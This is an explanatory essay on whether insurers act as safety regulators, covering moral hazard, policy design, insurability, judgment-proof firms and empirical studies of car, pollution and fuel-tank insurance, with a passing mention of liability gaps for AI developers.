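# When insurers set safety rules: which risks they reduce and which they miss

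## How do insurers come to set safety rules?

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay for certain losses of a policyholder in return for a fee called the premium. Its main purpose is to spread risk. If one household in a thousand loses its home to fire each year, few could bear that loss alone, but a thousand households can each pay a thousandth of it. Insurers also inspect buildings, charge careful customers less, write safety codes and turn away people who ignore them. Legal scholars call the use of such measures to make policyholders safer "regulation by insurance", and they disagree about how well it works and for which risks.

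### What a policy contains

An insurer bases a premium on the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million gives an expected yearly loss of $10,000. The insurer charges that plus an amount for its staff, its profit and the possibility that it has misjudged the odds. Underwriting is deciding whether to accept a customer, at what price and on what terms.

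Few policies pay every loss in full. The policyholder bears the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from cover. Most general liability policies, for example, exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Conditions are duties the policyholder must carry out to collect. Insurers also buy reinsurance, which means paying another insurer to take over part of their risk. This keeps a single hurricane from ruining a company with many customers on the same coast.

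First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as damage to its factory. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder must pay others for harm done to them. First-party insurance is much older. The legal scholar Kenneth Abraham recounts in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (2005) that marine and fire insurance dominated the trade for most of the nineteenth century. Liability insurance reached the United States from Britain only in the 1880s, at first for employers whose workers sued them. Judges feared that an insured railroad would run its trains carelessly because it would have no damages to pay. They recognized only late in the century that an insurer could charge more for riskier conduct.

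Who owns the insurer also matters. Investors own a stock insurer and take its profits, while policyholders own a mutual insurer. In 1814, an English court thought insurance against one's own wrongful acts was generally illegal, but allowed it where the policyholders were also the insurers, because they would gain as much from keeping payments down as from collecting them.

### Why firms accept the rules

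An insurer can raise the price, refuse a claim or end the contract, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its threats are effective because many people and firms cannot operate without cover. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) describes insurers as gatekeepers. Most people need a mortgage to buy a house, and lenders require homeowners' insurance first. Most American states forbid driving without liability cover, and lawyers, doctors and engineers can hardly practise without it. States also require employers to insure against injuries to their workers, and commercial customers often ask contractors for proof of insurance before letting them on site.

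Insurers have less power to set rules when buyers can ignore their advice. Large companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue the people who run the firm. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) draws on earlier interviews with these insurers, who neither made cover depend on safer management nor gave much useful advice. One veteran of the business recalled sending a customer detailed recommendations, which the customer sent back, not wanting them in the files. The interviewers thought this was because executives buy the cover with shareholders' money and would rather not be monitored.

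### Moral hazard, and a factory that may burn

One reason insurers want safety rules is moral hazard, the weakening of a person's or firm's reason to take care once someone else will pay for the loss. According to Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, nineteenth-century fire insurers coined the term to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation. The public already believed that insurance could have bad effects, and insurers added the assurance that they could control those effects, partly by refusing the wrong customers. Economists later dropped the part about character, because honest people also respond to incentives. Baker thinks they then exaggerated how strongly real insurance changes behaviour.

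Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would do $10 million of damage, and $400,000 sprinklers would cut that damage to $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year without sprinklers and $20,000 with them. An uninsured owner who installs them saves $80,000 a year on average and recovers the cost in five years, ignoring interest.

Suppose the owner now has full cover at a premium of $100,000, with or without sprinklers. The sprinklers still cost $400,000, but the insurer gets the whole saving, so even an honest owner has no financial reason to buy them. If the insurer cuts the premium by $80,000 for a building with sprinklers, the owner's calculation is the same as it was without insurance, and the insurer is no worse off.

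The table below compares this remedy with two others, a deductible and a policy limit. The figures ignore the insurer's own costs.

| Arrangement | Owner's average yearly cost without sprinklers | With sprinklers | Time to repay $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5 years |
| Full cover, flat premium | $100,000 | $100,000 | Never |
| Full cover, premium follows the risk | $100,000 | $20,000 | 5 years |
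| $500,000 deductible, flat premium | $100,000 | $100,000 | Never |
| $6 million limit, flat premium | $100,000 | $60,000 | 10 years |

The deductible, though a common remedy for moral hazard, gives the owner a reason to prevent fires but not to make a large fire smaller. Even the smaller fire does more than $500,000 of damage, so the owner pays that amount either way. The limit works better here because it leaves the owner to pay the top $4 million of a big fire, a loss that sprinklers would prevent. But that loss might close the factory, which is what people buy insurance to avoid.

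### The insurer's tools

Price is the most basic tool. Insurers adjust premiums to what they can see of a customer in advance and, through experience rating, to the customer's past claims. Some car insurers track driving electronically. Price works less well when contracts are short, and Logue points out that insurance contracts usually last a year. The factory's owner needs five years of discounts, and would probably get them, since any rival insurer can see the sprinklers and would want the building. A discount for a precaution that is hard to see from outside, such as better training for the night shift, has no such protection.

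Insurers use deductibles, limits and exclusions to leave part of the risk with the policyholder, and they choose that part with moral hazard in mind. For instance, environmental liability policies generally exclude gradual pollution because a firm is more likely to know about a slow leak than to foresee a sudden spill.

Insurers also inspect some of what they insure. Cover for boilers and machinery includes inspection of the equipment, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Logue traces insurer inspection to this line of business. An insurer's inspector has an advantage over an outside consultant, because the inspector's employer pays if the advice is bad and the boiler explodes. Baker and Swedloff make the same point about loss-prevention advice in general. To get compensation from a consultant, a customer must prove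 negligence, while a policyholder need only show a loss that the policy covers.

After an inspection, the insurer can make repairs a condition of cover or refuse to insure at all. Yet Logue finds that insurers give surprisingly few such direct orders, and he suspects that American accident law is the reason. An insurer that does a safety inspection badly may owe damages to the people who get hurt. Officials at several large insurers told him that this risk made them reluctant to involve themselves in customers' safety decisions, though he had no data to check their claim.

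Insurers also give safety advice that customers need not follow. They teach employers how to rearrange a workplace, review product designs and warnings for manufacturers, and send engineers to inspect landfills. An insurer may offer no discount for following its advice, because it often cannot measure how much a given precaution is worth.

Some safety work makes sense for insurers only if they do it together, because every insurer benefits from it whoever pays. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Property insurers pay for a laboratory that subjects buildings to simulated hurricanes. Fire insurers helped write many of the codes that builders now follow. Insurers also grade towns on their building rules and on how well officials enforce them, and individual companies may use the grades in setting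 premiums. This gives local politicians a reason to tighten the rules, when otherwise they would rarely have one except just after a disaster.

Finally, when a customer claims, the insurer can investigate the loss, dispute it, or cancel the policy if it discovers that the customer lied in the application. Checking every application in advance would cost a great deal, so insurers accept most answers and look hard only at those of the few customers who later claim. Liability insurers usually control the customer's legal defence as well, and here their interests can differ from the public's, because money saved by winning a lawsuit is worth as much to the insurer as money saved by preventing an accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) regards this gap between reducing liability and reducing harm as the most severe way in which regulation by insurance can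 fail. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and is not opposed to regulation by insurance.

### The case for insurers as regulators

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the fullest argument that these tools together amount to something like government in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurance can make people more careful, although economists usually treat it as a cause of carelessness, and that in some fields insurers regulate conduct better than public agencies do. They base the argument on information and incentives.

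Anyone who sets a safety standard has to know how people behave, what harm follows and what precautions cost. Agencies inspect a small sample of what they regulate. Courts hear the few cases that do not settle, and learn only what the parties choose to tell them. Insurers need the same facts to price policies and check claims, and they pool their records through rating bureaus. They often know more about a risk than the policyholder does. For example, an insurer with records of thousands of fires can tell a factory owner how much sprinklers reduce losses.

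The argument about incentives is that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an official who sets a poor standard does not bear the loss. The insurer either pays too many claims or charges too much and loses customers. Once it has collected the premium, it keeps more of that money for every accident it prevents before the policy ends. Competition should strengthen this incentive, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut its price by more than the precaution costs and take business from its rivals. Trout adds that a mutual has the clearest motive, because its customers own the company and would benefit from lower losses.

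In a condensed version of the article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the two professors contrast government mandates with the menus that insurers offer. A mandate obliges every factory to install sprinklers, while a premium discount lets each owner compare the cost with the savings. The owner in the example above would install them, but the owner of an awkward old building where sprinklers cost $2 million would need 25 years to recover the money and would probably decline. Ben-Shahar and Logue think that a premium adjusted to risk comes close to a Pigouvian tax, the economists' term for a charge that makes people pay for the harm they cause. Insurers also turn vague legal duties into usable rules. For example, the law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and claims adjusters presume that the driver behind is to blame in a rear-end collision.

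Logue and his co-author do not claim that insurers always do better than agencies and courts, and they concede that the profit motive does not solve every problem. In a sympathetic review, *Insurance as Safety Regulator* (2012), Catherine Sharkey noted that some of their claims had not yet been tested empirically. Logue later called his account of insurers' advantages the most optimistic version of the story. Trout proposes a stricter standard, the net regulatory effect, which requires insured parties to cause less harm than they would have caused uninsured, after counting moral hazard. He places Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who argue that insurers seldom achieve this, among the dissenters.

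Even on the optimistic account, the whole mechanism depends on what the insurer expects to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of states where injured drivers claim mainly from their own insurers, which therefore have no reason to charge more for a heavy vehicle that protects its driver but crushes other people's cars. The same problem can arise with the factory. Suppose that its fire would also send smoke over a nearby town and cost 50,000 residents $40 each, and that none of them would sue over so small a sum. The expected harm is $20,000 a year. Equipment that contained the smoke for $60,000 would prevent enough harm to cover its cost in three years, but it would not lower the insurer's expected payments, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount for it or send an inspector to ask about it.

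## Which harms reach an insurer's accounts, and which do not?

The factory's smoke costs the insurer nothing because nobody sues over a $40 loss. Other harms go unpaid for other reasons. Before a liability insurer pays for a harm, somebody must notice it, trace it to a policyholder, have a legal right to compensation and claim it. The claim must also fall within the policy period and outside the exclusions, and the insurer pays only up to the policy limit. The insurer has little financial reason to prevent harm it doesn't pay for.

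### Seven steps from a leak to a payment

Suppose a plant leaks a cleaning solvent into a town's wells for ten years. The water looks and tastes normal, so the leak costs the plant's insurer nothing until somebody tests it. A test then finds the solvent, but three plants nearby use the same one, and a resident who wants compensation has to show which plant it came from. Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, names health and environmental risks as cases where the person responsible may escape a lawsuit, because the harm is hard to trace or because many people each bear a little of it.

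The resident also needs a right to compensation. A resident who has fallen ill may have one, but a resident who drank the water and is only worried probably does not. A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes, so it pays nothing for harm that the law does not require the policyholder to compensate. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point about AI developers in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A developer may escape liability through a gap in existing law, a new legal shield, a federal law that overrides the state's, or a failure to enforce the law. Its insurance then stops reflecting the risk it creates, even if the state requires it to be insured.

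A resident with a right to compensation must still claim it. Someone who spent $100 on a water filter will not pay a lawyer to get the money back. If 10,000 neighbours bought the same filter, the plant has done $1 million of damage and may not face any claims. Diffuse harms, which are small for each person but affect many people, usually go unclaimed and so do not reach the insurer's accounts.

Residents who became ill have more reason to sue, but they may do so twenty years after they drank the water. Risks whose claims arrive years after the conduct that caused them are called long-tail risks, and whether a liability insurer covers them depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy pays for injuries that happened while it was in force, however late the lawsuit, while a claims-made policy pays only for claims that arrive while it is in force. Abraham (2015), in *Risk Aversion, Insurance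 Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation*, recounts that American malpractice insurers switched from occurrence to claims-made policies in the mid-1970s, when legal and economic change became harder to predict. Insurers of general business liability made similar changes in the mid-1980s.

If a plant has closed or dropped its cover by the time residents sue, it has no claims-made policy to cover the claim. An occurrence policy would still pay, but the insurer would learn the cost decades too late to raise the plant's premium, as happened with asbestos.

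An exclusion may bar even a claim that arrives in time. To limit their long-tail losses, insurers added an "absolute" pollution exclusion to general liability policies, which could prevent the residents from being paid by the insurer whatever the date of their claim. Insurers cannot exclude a danger they have not thought of, so they may pay for the first disaster and exclude the next. Trout gives terrorism and the closure of businesses in a pandemic as risks that caught insurers completely off guard, with ruinous losses followed by a sudden shortage of cover or a jump in its price. Insurers set no safety rules for such a danger before the disaster because they do not foresee it, and those that exclude it afterwards have no losses of their own to prevent.

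A catastrophic harm, such as a plant explosion, is easy to notice and to trace to its source, and the victims have good reason to sue. But the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so its loss is the same whether the damage is twice the limit or two hundred times.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers also choose which risks to accept, and textbooks largely agree on the criteria. Many similar customers face an insurable risk, and their losses happen independently, so they are unlikely to all come in the same year. The losses are accidental, and definite enough in time, place and amount for both sides to agree that one has occurred. The insurer can estimate how often they will happen and how large they will be. No single event can bankrupt the insurer, and customers are willing to pay the resulting premium. Car collisions meet all these conditions.

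Abraham writes that without data to predict total losses, selling cover is more like gambling than insuring. The insurer adds a surcharge in case its estimate is wrong, and the higher price drives away customers who don't fear the loss enough to pay it. Customers also have reason to distrust an insurer that takes on unpredictable risks, since it may be bankrupt when they claim. American states have guaranty funds, through which solvent insurers pay the claims of failed ones, but the funds cover only limited amounts. If every insurer covered the same unpredictable risk, the insurers that pay into the funds could fail at the same time.

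Insurers apply these criteria to stay solvent, not to rank dangers by the harm they do. The time and amount of loss from a slow leak are hard to pin down, losses from a new technology are hard to estimate, and losses from a disaster that strikes a whole region are not independent of each other. The limits of what is insurable can change. Trout calls insurability highly subjective because it depends on how much risk insurers want to take. Where past claims are a poor guide, some insurers model how a loss would happen, for example with physics-based simulations of hurricane damage.

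### The insurer's share of the harm

A short calculation brings these steps together. Suppose that a certain kind of harmful event happens n times a year on average and does harm L each time. Society's expected yearly cost is nL. Let c be the share of the harm that becomes covered claims, after all the steps before the policy limit, and let M be the limit for one event. The insurer's expected yearly cost is then:

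n × min(cL, M)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The expression leaves out deductibles and the cost of defending lawsuits. It closely resembles one in Shavell's 1983 model, where a firm's expected liability is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

The three risks below are invented, and each has a policy limit of $100 million per event. Risk A is 200 small accidents a year that each do $50,000 of harm, 80% of which becomes covered claims. Risk B is one pollution release a year that does $10 million of harm, or $100 to each of 100,000 people, and only 1% of that harm becomes covered claims. Risk C is a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that would do $20 billion of harm, all of which would become covered claims without the limit. The amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

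| Risk | Society's expected cost | Insurer's expected cost | Gain to society from halving how often it happens | Gain to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frequent accidents | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| B: diffuse pollution | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| C: rare disaster | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |

Suppose a precaution costing $1 million a year would halve any one of these three. Society would gain from buying it in every case, but the insurer would gain only for A. An insurer that sent its inspectors where they saved it the most money would send them to A, even though A's expected harm is half that of C.

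The insurer neglects B and C for different reasons, so fixing one problem would not fix the other. If a cheap way to claim raised c for B from 1% to 50%, the insurer's cost would rise from $100,000 to $5 million a year, and it would start to care about pollution. A higher limit would make no difference to B. For C, the share that victims claim hardly matters, because even 1% of $20 billion is $200 million, twice the limit.

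For C, the insurer's incentive depends on the limit. If the limit were raised to $2 billion, halving the chance of the disaster would save the insurer $1 million a year instead of $50,000, though society would still gain ten times as much. Under either limit, the insurer would have no reason to make the disaster smaller unless it could bring the loss below the limit, because it pays the same for a $10 billion disaster as for a $20 billion one.

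In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) listed the chance that a firm cannot pay and the chance that nobody sues it as separate reasons for regulating safety directly. Later writers tended to merge them. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) complained that economists were using "disappearing defendants" and "judgment proof injurers" as synonyms, and proposed distinguishing defendants who escape a lawsuit from those who lose one and cannot pay.

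### Cutting claims without cutting harm

An insurer can reduce its liability without reducing harm by lowering c, the share of harm that turns into covered claims. Halving c for A would save the insurer $4 million a year, the same as halving the number of accidents, but the victims would bear the losses it no longer covered. Trout gives the example of a firm that destroys records of its own negligence, which reduces its liability but prevents no accidents. He expects liability insurers to prefer legal manoeuvres wherever these cost less than prevention.

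He argues that the law can make such manoeuvres less attractive. Under a negligence rule, a firm owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, which lawyers can dispute at length. Under strict liability, a firm owes damages for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it gains less from arguing and more from preventing the accident.

Trout sees a further drawback to negligence. Courts tend to judge reasonable care by what the industry usually does. An insurer that covers a whole industry might therefore avoid paying for research that would raise the usual standard, because every customer would then have to meet it or risk losing in court. The insurer would help the worst firms catch up but would have less interest in improving the best. Trout thinks the insurer might want a higher standard, however, if accidents were very common or losses varied widely from year to year.

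### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that might cause a disaster often has little reason to buy a higher insurance limit. Shavell (1986) explains why in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He uses "judgment-proof" for anyone who cannot pay everything they might owe, while lawyers sometimes use it only for people who own nothing a court could take. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a risk of losing $30,000, because he cannot lose more. If he bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for the $70,000 of harm that he would never have had to pay for himself.

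Shavell proves that, under strict liability, a person who dislikes risk will buy no liability insurance if his assets are below a certain level. Someone indifferent to risk will buy none if his assets are smaller than the harm he might do. Economists often assume that firms are indifferent to risk.

Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could do billions of dollars of harm. The company may build the plant even if it is not worth the danger to its neighbours, and may then spend too little on safety.

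Suppose that the firm that might cause disaster C is worth $1 billion and has the $100 million policy. Of the expected cost of $20 million a year, the insurer bears $100,000 and the firm $1 million. The victims bear the other $18.9 million unless somebody else helps them. Cover for the full $20 billion would cost at least $20 million a year, and 95% of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would not bear even without insurance.

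The judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, and avoiding all liability can be worthwhile even for a firm that could pay only part of the damages. The economist T. Randolph Beard found that the problem is also reduced when a firm would lose everything in an accident. Its victims would otherwise have taken the money it spent on safety, so safety effectively costs the firm less. Trout, following Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005), notes that this effect matters little when the accident is unlikely. He adds that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that judgment-proofness affects what firms do.

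A government can require such firms to buy insurance. Shavell's 2005 paper illustrates the benefit with a person who has $100,000 and no insurance, and who gains $100 on average by cutting the chance of a large accident by a tenth of a percentage point. If he has $500,000 of cover and the premium reflects how careful he is, the same effort saves him $500. The $2 billion limit affects C in the same way.

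But this works only for care that the insurer can see, and the insurer may not be able to tell how well an electricity company trains its operators. Shavell imagines a company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If better training would not lower its premium, the company might train its staff less than it would if its own $200 million were at stake.

### The fear of a ruinous loss

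Insurers care a great deal about how losses are spread over time, which these averages leave out. B and C both cost the insurer $100,000 a year on average, but B costs about that much every year, while C will probably cost nothing for centuries and could then cost $100 million at once. An insurer with $300 million of capital, the money it holds to absorb losses, would lose a third of it.

Insurers give a large possible loss more weight than its expected cost alone would justify, because managers want the company to survive. Trout points out that regulators also intervene more as an insurer's capital runs down, and can eventually take control of the company. People in the trade told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, which is hearsay but fits these incentives. He concludes that insurers exposed to catastrophes work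 hard to prevent them.

The effect of this fear depends on the limit. Suppose the insurer fears a loss from C enough to count it at ten times its average. Halving the chance of C is then worth $500,000 a year to the insurer, still a twentieth of the gain to society. With the same fear and a limit of $2 billion, it is worth $10 million a year, which equals the gain to society, so the insurer might well treat C as seriously as the public would want.

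Fear of large swings in their losses also makes insurers unwilling to have much at stake in a catastrophe. This is part of why they exclude catastrophes or set lower limits on coverage for them, and an exclusion costs less than a team of engineers to reduce the risk. Insurers have typically left the market when faced with new catastrophic risks, and governments had to press them to cover nuclear plants and, after 2001, terrorism.

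### Dangers an insurer misses and dangers it can ignore

An insurer may do nothing about a danger because it does not know of it or because it will not have to pay. If it would have to pay, learning of the danger can be enough to change its behaviour. In the 1990s, newspapers often reported that computers might fail at the start of 2000, and insurers responded by excluding such losses and pressing customers to repair their systems. Trout thinks recognizing a danger greatly improves an insurer's ability to price it, even if its models are very uncertain. In his view, insurers have done fairly well with risks they knew to be uncertain, such as nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths.

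If the insurer will not have to pay for a harm, as with the factory's smoke, better information changes little. The insurer is also likely to learn less about that harm over time, because it receives no claims for it and has no reason to ask about it on the application form. The superior information that Logue and Ben-Shahar credit to insurers is therefore mostly about harms that people claim for.

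## Does insurance make people more careful or less?

In the factory example, insurance weakened the owner's reason to take care only when the premium ignored the risk. Whether real policyholders take less care is hard to measure, because people choose their insurance. Worriers may buy more of it and also take more care, while reckless people may buy more because they expect to need it. Comparing insured and uninsured people therefore mixes the effect of insurance with the differences between the people. The better studies look for a change that policyholders did not choose, such as a new law in some states, and compare the change in accidents there with the change elsewhere. Economists call this method difference in differences.

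### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

The number of American states requiring drivers to carry insurance rose from only a few in 1970 to 45 by 1997. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used this change to estimate how insurance affects driving. Their data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, and they allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes in income, unemployment and the mix of vehicles.

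They found that the laws cut the share of drivers without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. The laws changed only some drivers' insurance, since many would have bought it anyway and others never did. The two economists used the laws to isolate the drivers who switched, and estimated that deaths rise by about 2% for each percentage point the uninsured share falls.

Some of their other results fit this poorly. If the laws moved 2.4% of drivers into insurance and each point adds 2% to deaths, the laws should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they got one estimate slightly below zero and another slightly above, neither statistically significant. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, and that this hid the carelessness of the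 newly insured. That is plausible, but the 2% figure is less certain than it looks. *On the road again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, also suggests that insurance makes drivers less careful. It found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of cover.

Shavell showed that compulsory insurance can make "judgment-proof" people, who have few assets, more careful if their premiums reflect how careful they are. Many drivers who bought insurance because of compulsory insurance laws probably had few assets, but they seem to have become less careful. The most likely reason is that insurers at the time could see a driver's age and accident record but not how he drove.

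Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault insurance, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. In a fault-based system, the careless driver's insurer pays the people he injures. In a no-fault system, each driver's own insurer pays for his injuries whoever caused the crash, and he can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a set threshold. A careless driver therefore owes less to others. Most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier studies had measured the combined effect of both changes. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They estimated that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 American lives a year, although the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when they looked only at the years around each change.

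Other researchers have disagreed about no-fault. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that it increased deaths. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data in 1986 and found the opposite, and two other teams found no significant effect. Trout relies on a 2010 review from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and concludes that the literature offers no conclusive evidence that no-fault raises accident rates. He infers that insurers control moral hazard about equally well whether they cover a driver's own injuries or injuries the driver causes to others.

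Extending that inference far beyond cars would be unwise. Careless drivers may be killed in the crashes they cause, so they have a reason to take care even when they are insured. The same reasoning may explain a finding, cited by the law professor Peter Molk, that more generous payments from workers' compensation, the insurance for employees hurt at work, had no significant effect on the number of accidents. Trout also notes that drivers are unusual because anyone on the road may injure someone or be injured, whereas in pollution a few firms endanger many people who could not do the same to them.

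### Pollution insurance in China

A factory that pollutes a river mostly harms other people, so insurance might weaken its care more. China began pilot schemes for environmental liability insurance in 2008, and local governments adopted them at different times. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) compared changes in firms after their area adopted a scheme with changes in firms elsewhere. Firms in the schemes made significantly less effort to treat their water pollution. The drop was smaller where officials supervised firms strictly, which suggests that public enforcement limited a decline that insurers did not prevent.

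A 2023 study of publicly listed companies, *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation*, used the same kind of comparison and reached a more favourable result. It found that the 2008 pilot promoted "green transformation", partly by making companies invest more efficiently. Both findings can be true, since a company may modernize its plants and still spend less on cleaning its waste water. But waste water treatment is more directly related to the harm that neighbours suffer.

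The most informative Chinese study is Cassidy, Wu and Zhang's *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, which examines a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating firms and circuit-board makers to buy pollution insurance. It compares these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. The mandate cut environmental violations by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%, which implies a fall from about two violations every three years to about one every five. Yet only half of the firms bought the insurance, and those that did committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that did not. The economists found some evidence that the insurance itself had made firms less careful, and that the difference did not arise merely because dirtier firms bought it.

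The uninsured firms improved too, probably because they expected their premiums, once they had to buy cover, to depend on their past violations. These findings give some support to both sides of the debate. The prospect of premiums tied to conduct reduced pollution a great deal, but the protection of an actual policy reversed a small part of that reduction.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. Old steel tanks under stations rust and eventually leak fuel into the groundwater. In the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds and paid for them mainly with a petrol tax. Owners typically paid the fund about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was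 new or forty years old.

By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and sent owners to private insurers from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

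| State | Cover after 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal technical standards were forcing owners to replace old tanks. They fell by about 1.5 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that difference comes to more than 3,000 leaks, or about $400 million at the average clean-up cost of $125,000.

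Private premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks early. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The economists estimated that an owner with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, but only about $2,700 by putting off the work for that year. Under a state fund, waiting was always cheaper. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and leaked less. The other half came from closures, because about the same share of stations closed in both states but those that closed in Michigan were more likely to be the leaky ones.

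Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks, since a reported leak raised the next premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and his co-authors think this unlikely, because an owner who failed to report a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers tested the soil before they bought a station. Some of Michigan's improvement may have come from work that owners would soon have had to do anyway, since federal rules required every owner to protect old tanks against rust by the end of 1998. The economists asked others to repeat the analysis in the nine states that closed their funds later.

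### Drivers who accept a tracking device

Car insurers have since found a way to monitor how people drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a device to plug into the car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking. Customers got a small discount for accepting the device, and a further discount or a surcharge at renewal depending on what it recorded. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

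Drivers who completed the programme made 23% fewer liability claims while the device was in their car than they did afterwards, adjusting for the trend among other customers. The estimated reduction for a fully monitored six months is about 30%. Zhu (2017) also found that drivers who joined such a programme improved.

The gain ended when the monitoring did, and only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman warn that people who refuse a device may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on drivers in general is probably smaller. The drivers who accepted it were also safer to begin with, which accounts for about a third of the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored customers. An insurer earns money from attracting these safer drivers without preventing any crashes.

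Insurers can also limit moral hazard when they write the contract. Eighteen American states have "valued policy" laws, which require an insurer to pay the full insured sum when a house burns down, even if the house was worth less, so an owner with too much insurance could profit from a fire. In *Playing with Fire?*, Molk examined more than four million home insurance claims from 2002 to 2011 and found lower rates of fire loss in those states. When Louisiana dropped its law in 2008, fire losses there rose. Molk suggests that few owners know about these laws, and that insurers subject to them may be more careful about whom they insure and for how much.

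### Insurers that managed lawsuits instead

Car and tank insurers could reduce their payments by preventing accidents. Some liability insurers find it easier to influence lawsuits than the conduct that leads to them. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed directors' and officers' insurers, concluded in 2006 that these insurers often fail to take measures that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct. A fraud can go on for years before shareholders sue, and there is no visible sign, like rust on a tank, for the insurer to look for.

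Shauhin Talesh, a scholar of law and society, studied insurance that pays when workers sue an employer for discrimination or similar wrongs. According to Trout's summary of the 2015 study, insurers spent most of their effort coaching employers to avoid lawsuits, and much less on making workplaces fairer. Some coaching may help workers, for instance if it leads an employer to investigate complaints. But documenting the reasons for a dismissal lowers an employer's legal risk whether or not the dismissal was fair. Researchers have since found that cyber insurers use lawyers in a similar way.

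These two studies show that an insurer may have a financial reason to prevent a kind of misconduct and still do little about it. Neither measured whether insured firms committed more fraud or discrimination than uninsured ones.

### More careful than whom?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that even the favourable studies do not show that insurers act as regulators. In their view, the prices, inspections and conditions that insurers use against moral hazard limit damage that insurance itself caused. To call this regulation, one would have to show the net regulatory effect that Trout asks for, which is that people are safer than they would be without insurance.

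Suppose 10 of every 1,000 uninsured drivers crash in a year, and ordinary insurance raises the number to 13. A tracking device that cuts crashes by 23% brings it back to 10. The insurer has prevented three crashes for every 1,000 customers, but the roads are only as safe as they would be if nobody had insurance.

Abraham and Schwarcz see several obstacles to insurers reducing risk. Competition tempts insurers to charge too little for a bad risk to win the customer. It also discourages them from paying for research, because rivals can copy the results. Because contracts are short, a customer may leave before the insurer has recovered what it spent on making them safer. Insurers also often lack good information about which precautions work and whether customers are taking them. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that deductibles are simply an absence of insurance, since the policyholder takes care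 over the uninsured part of the loss. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest.

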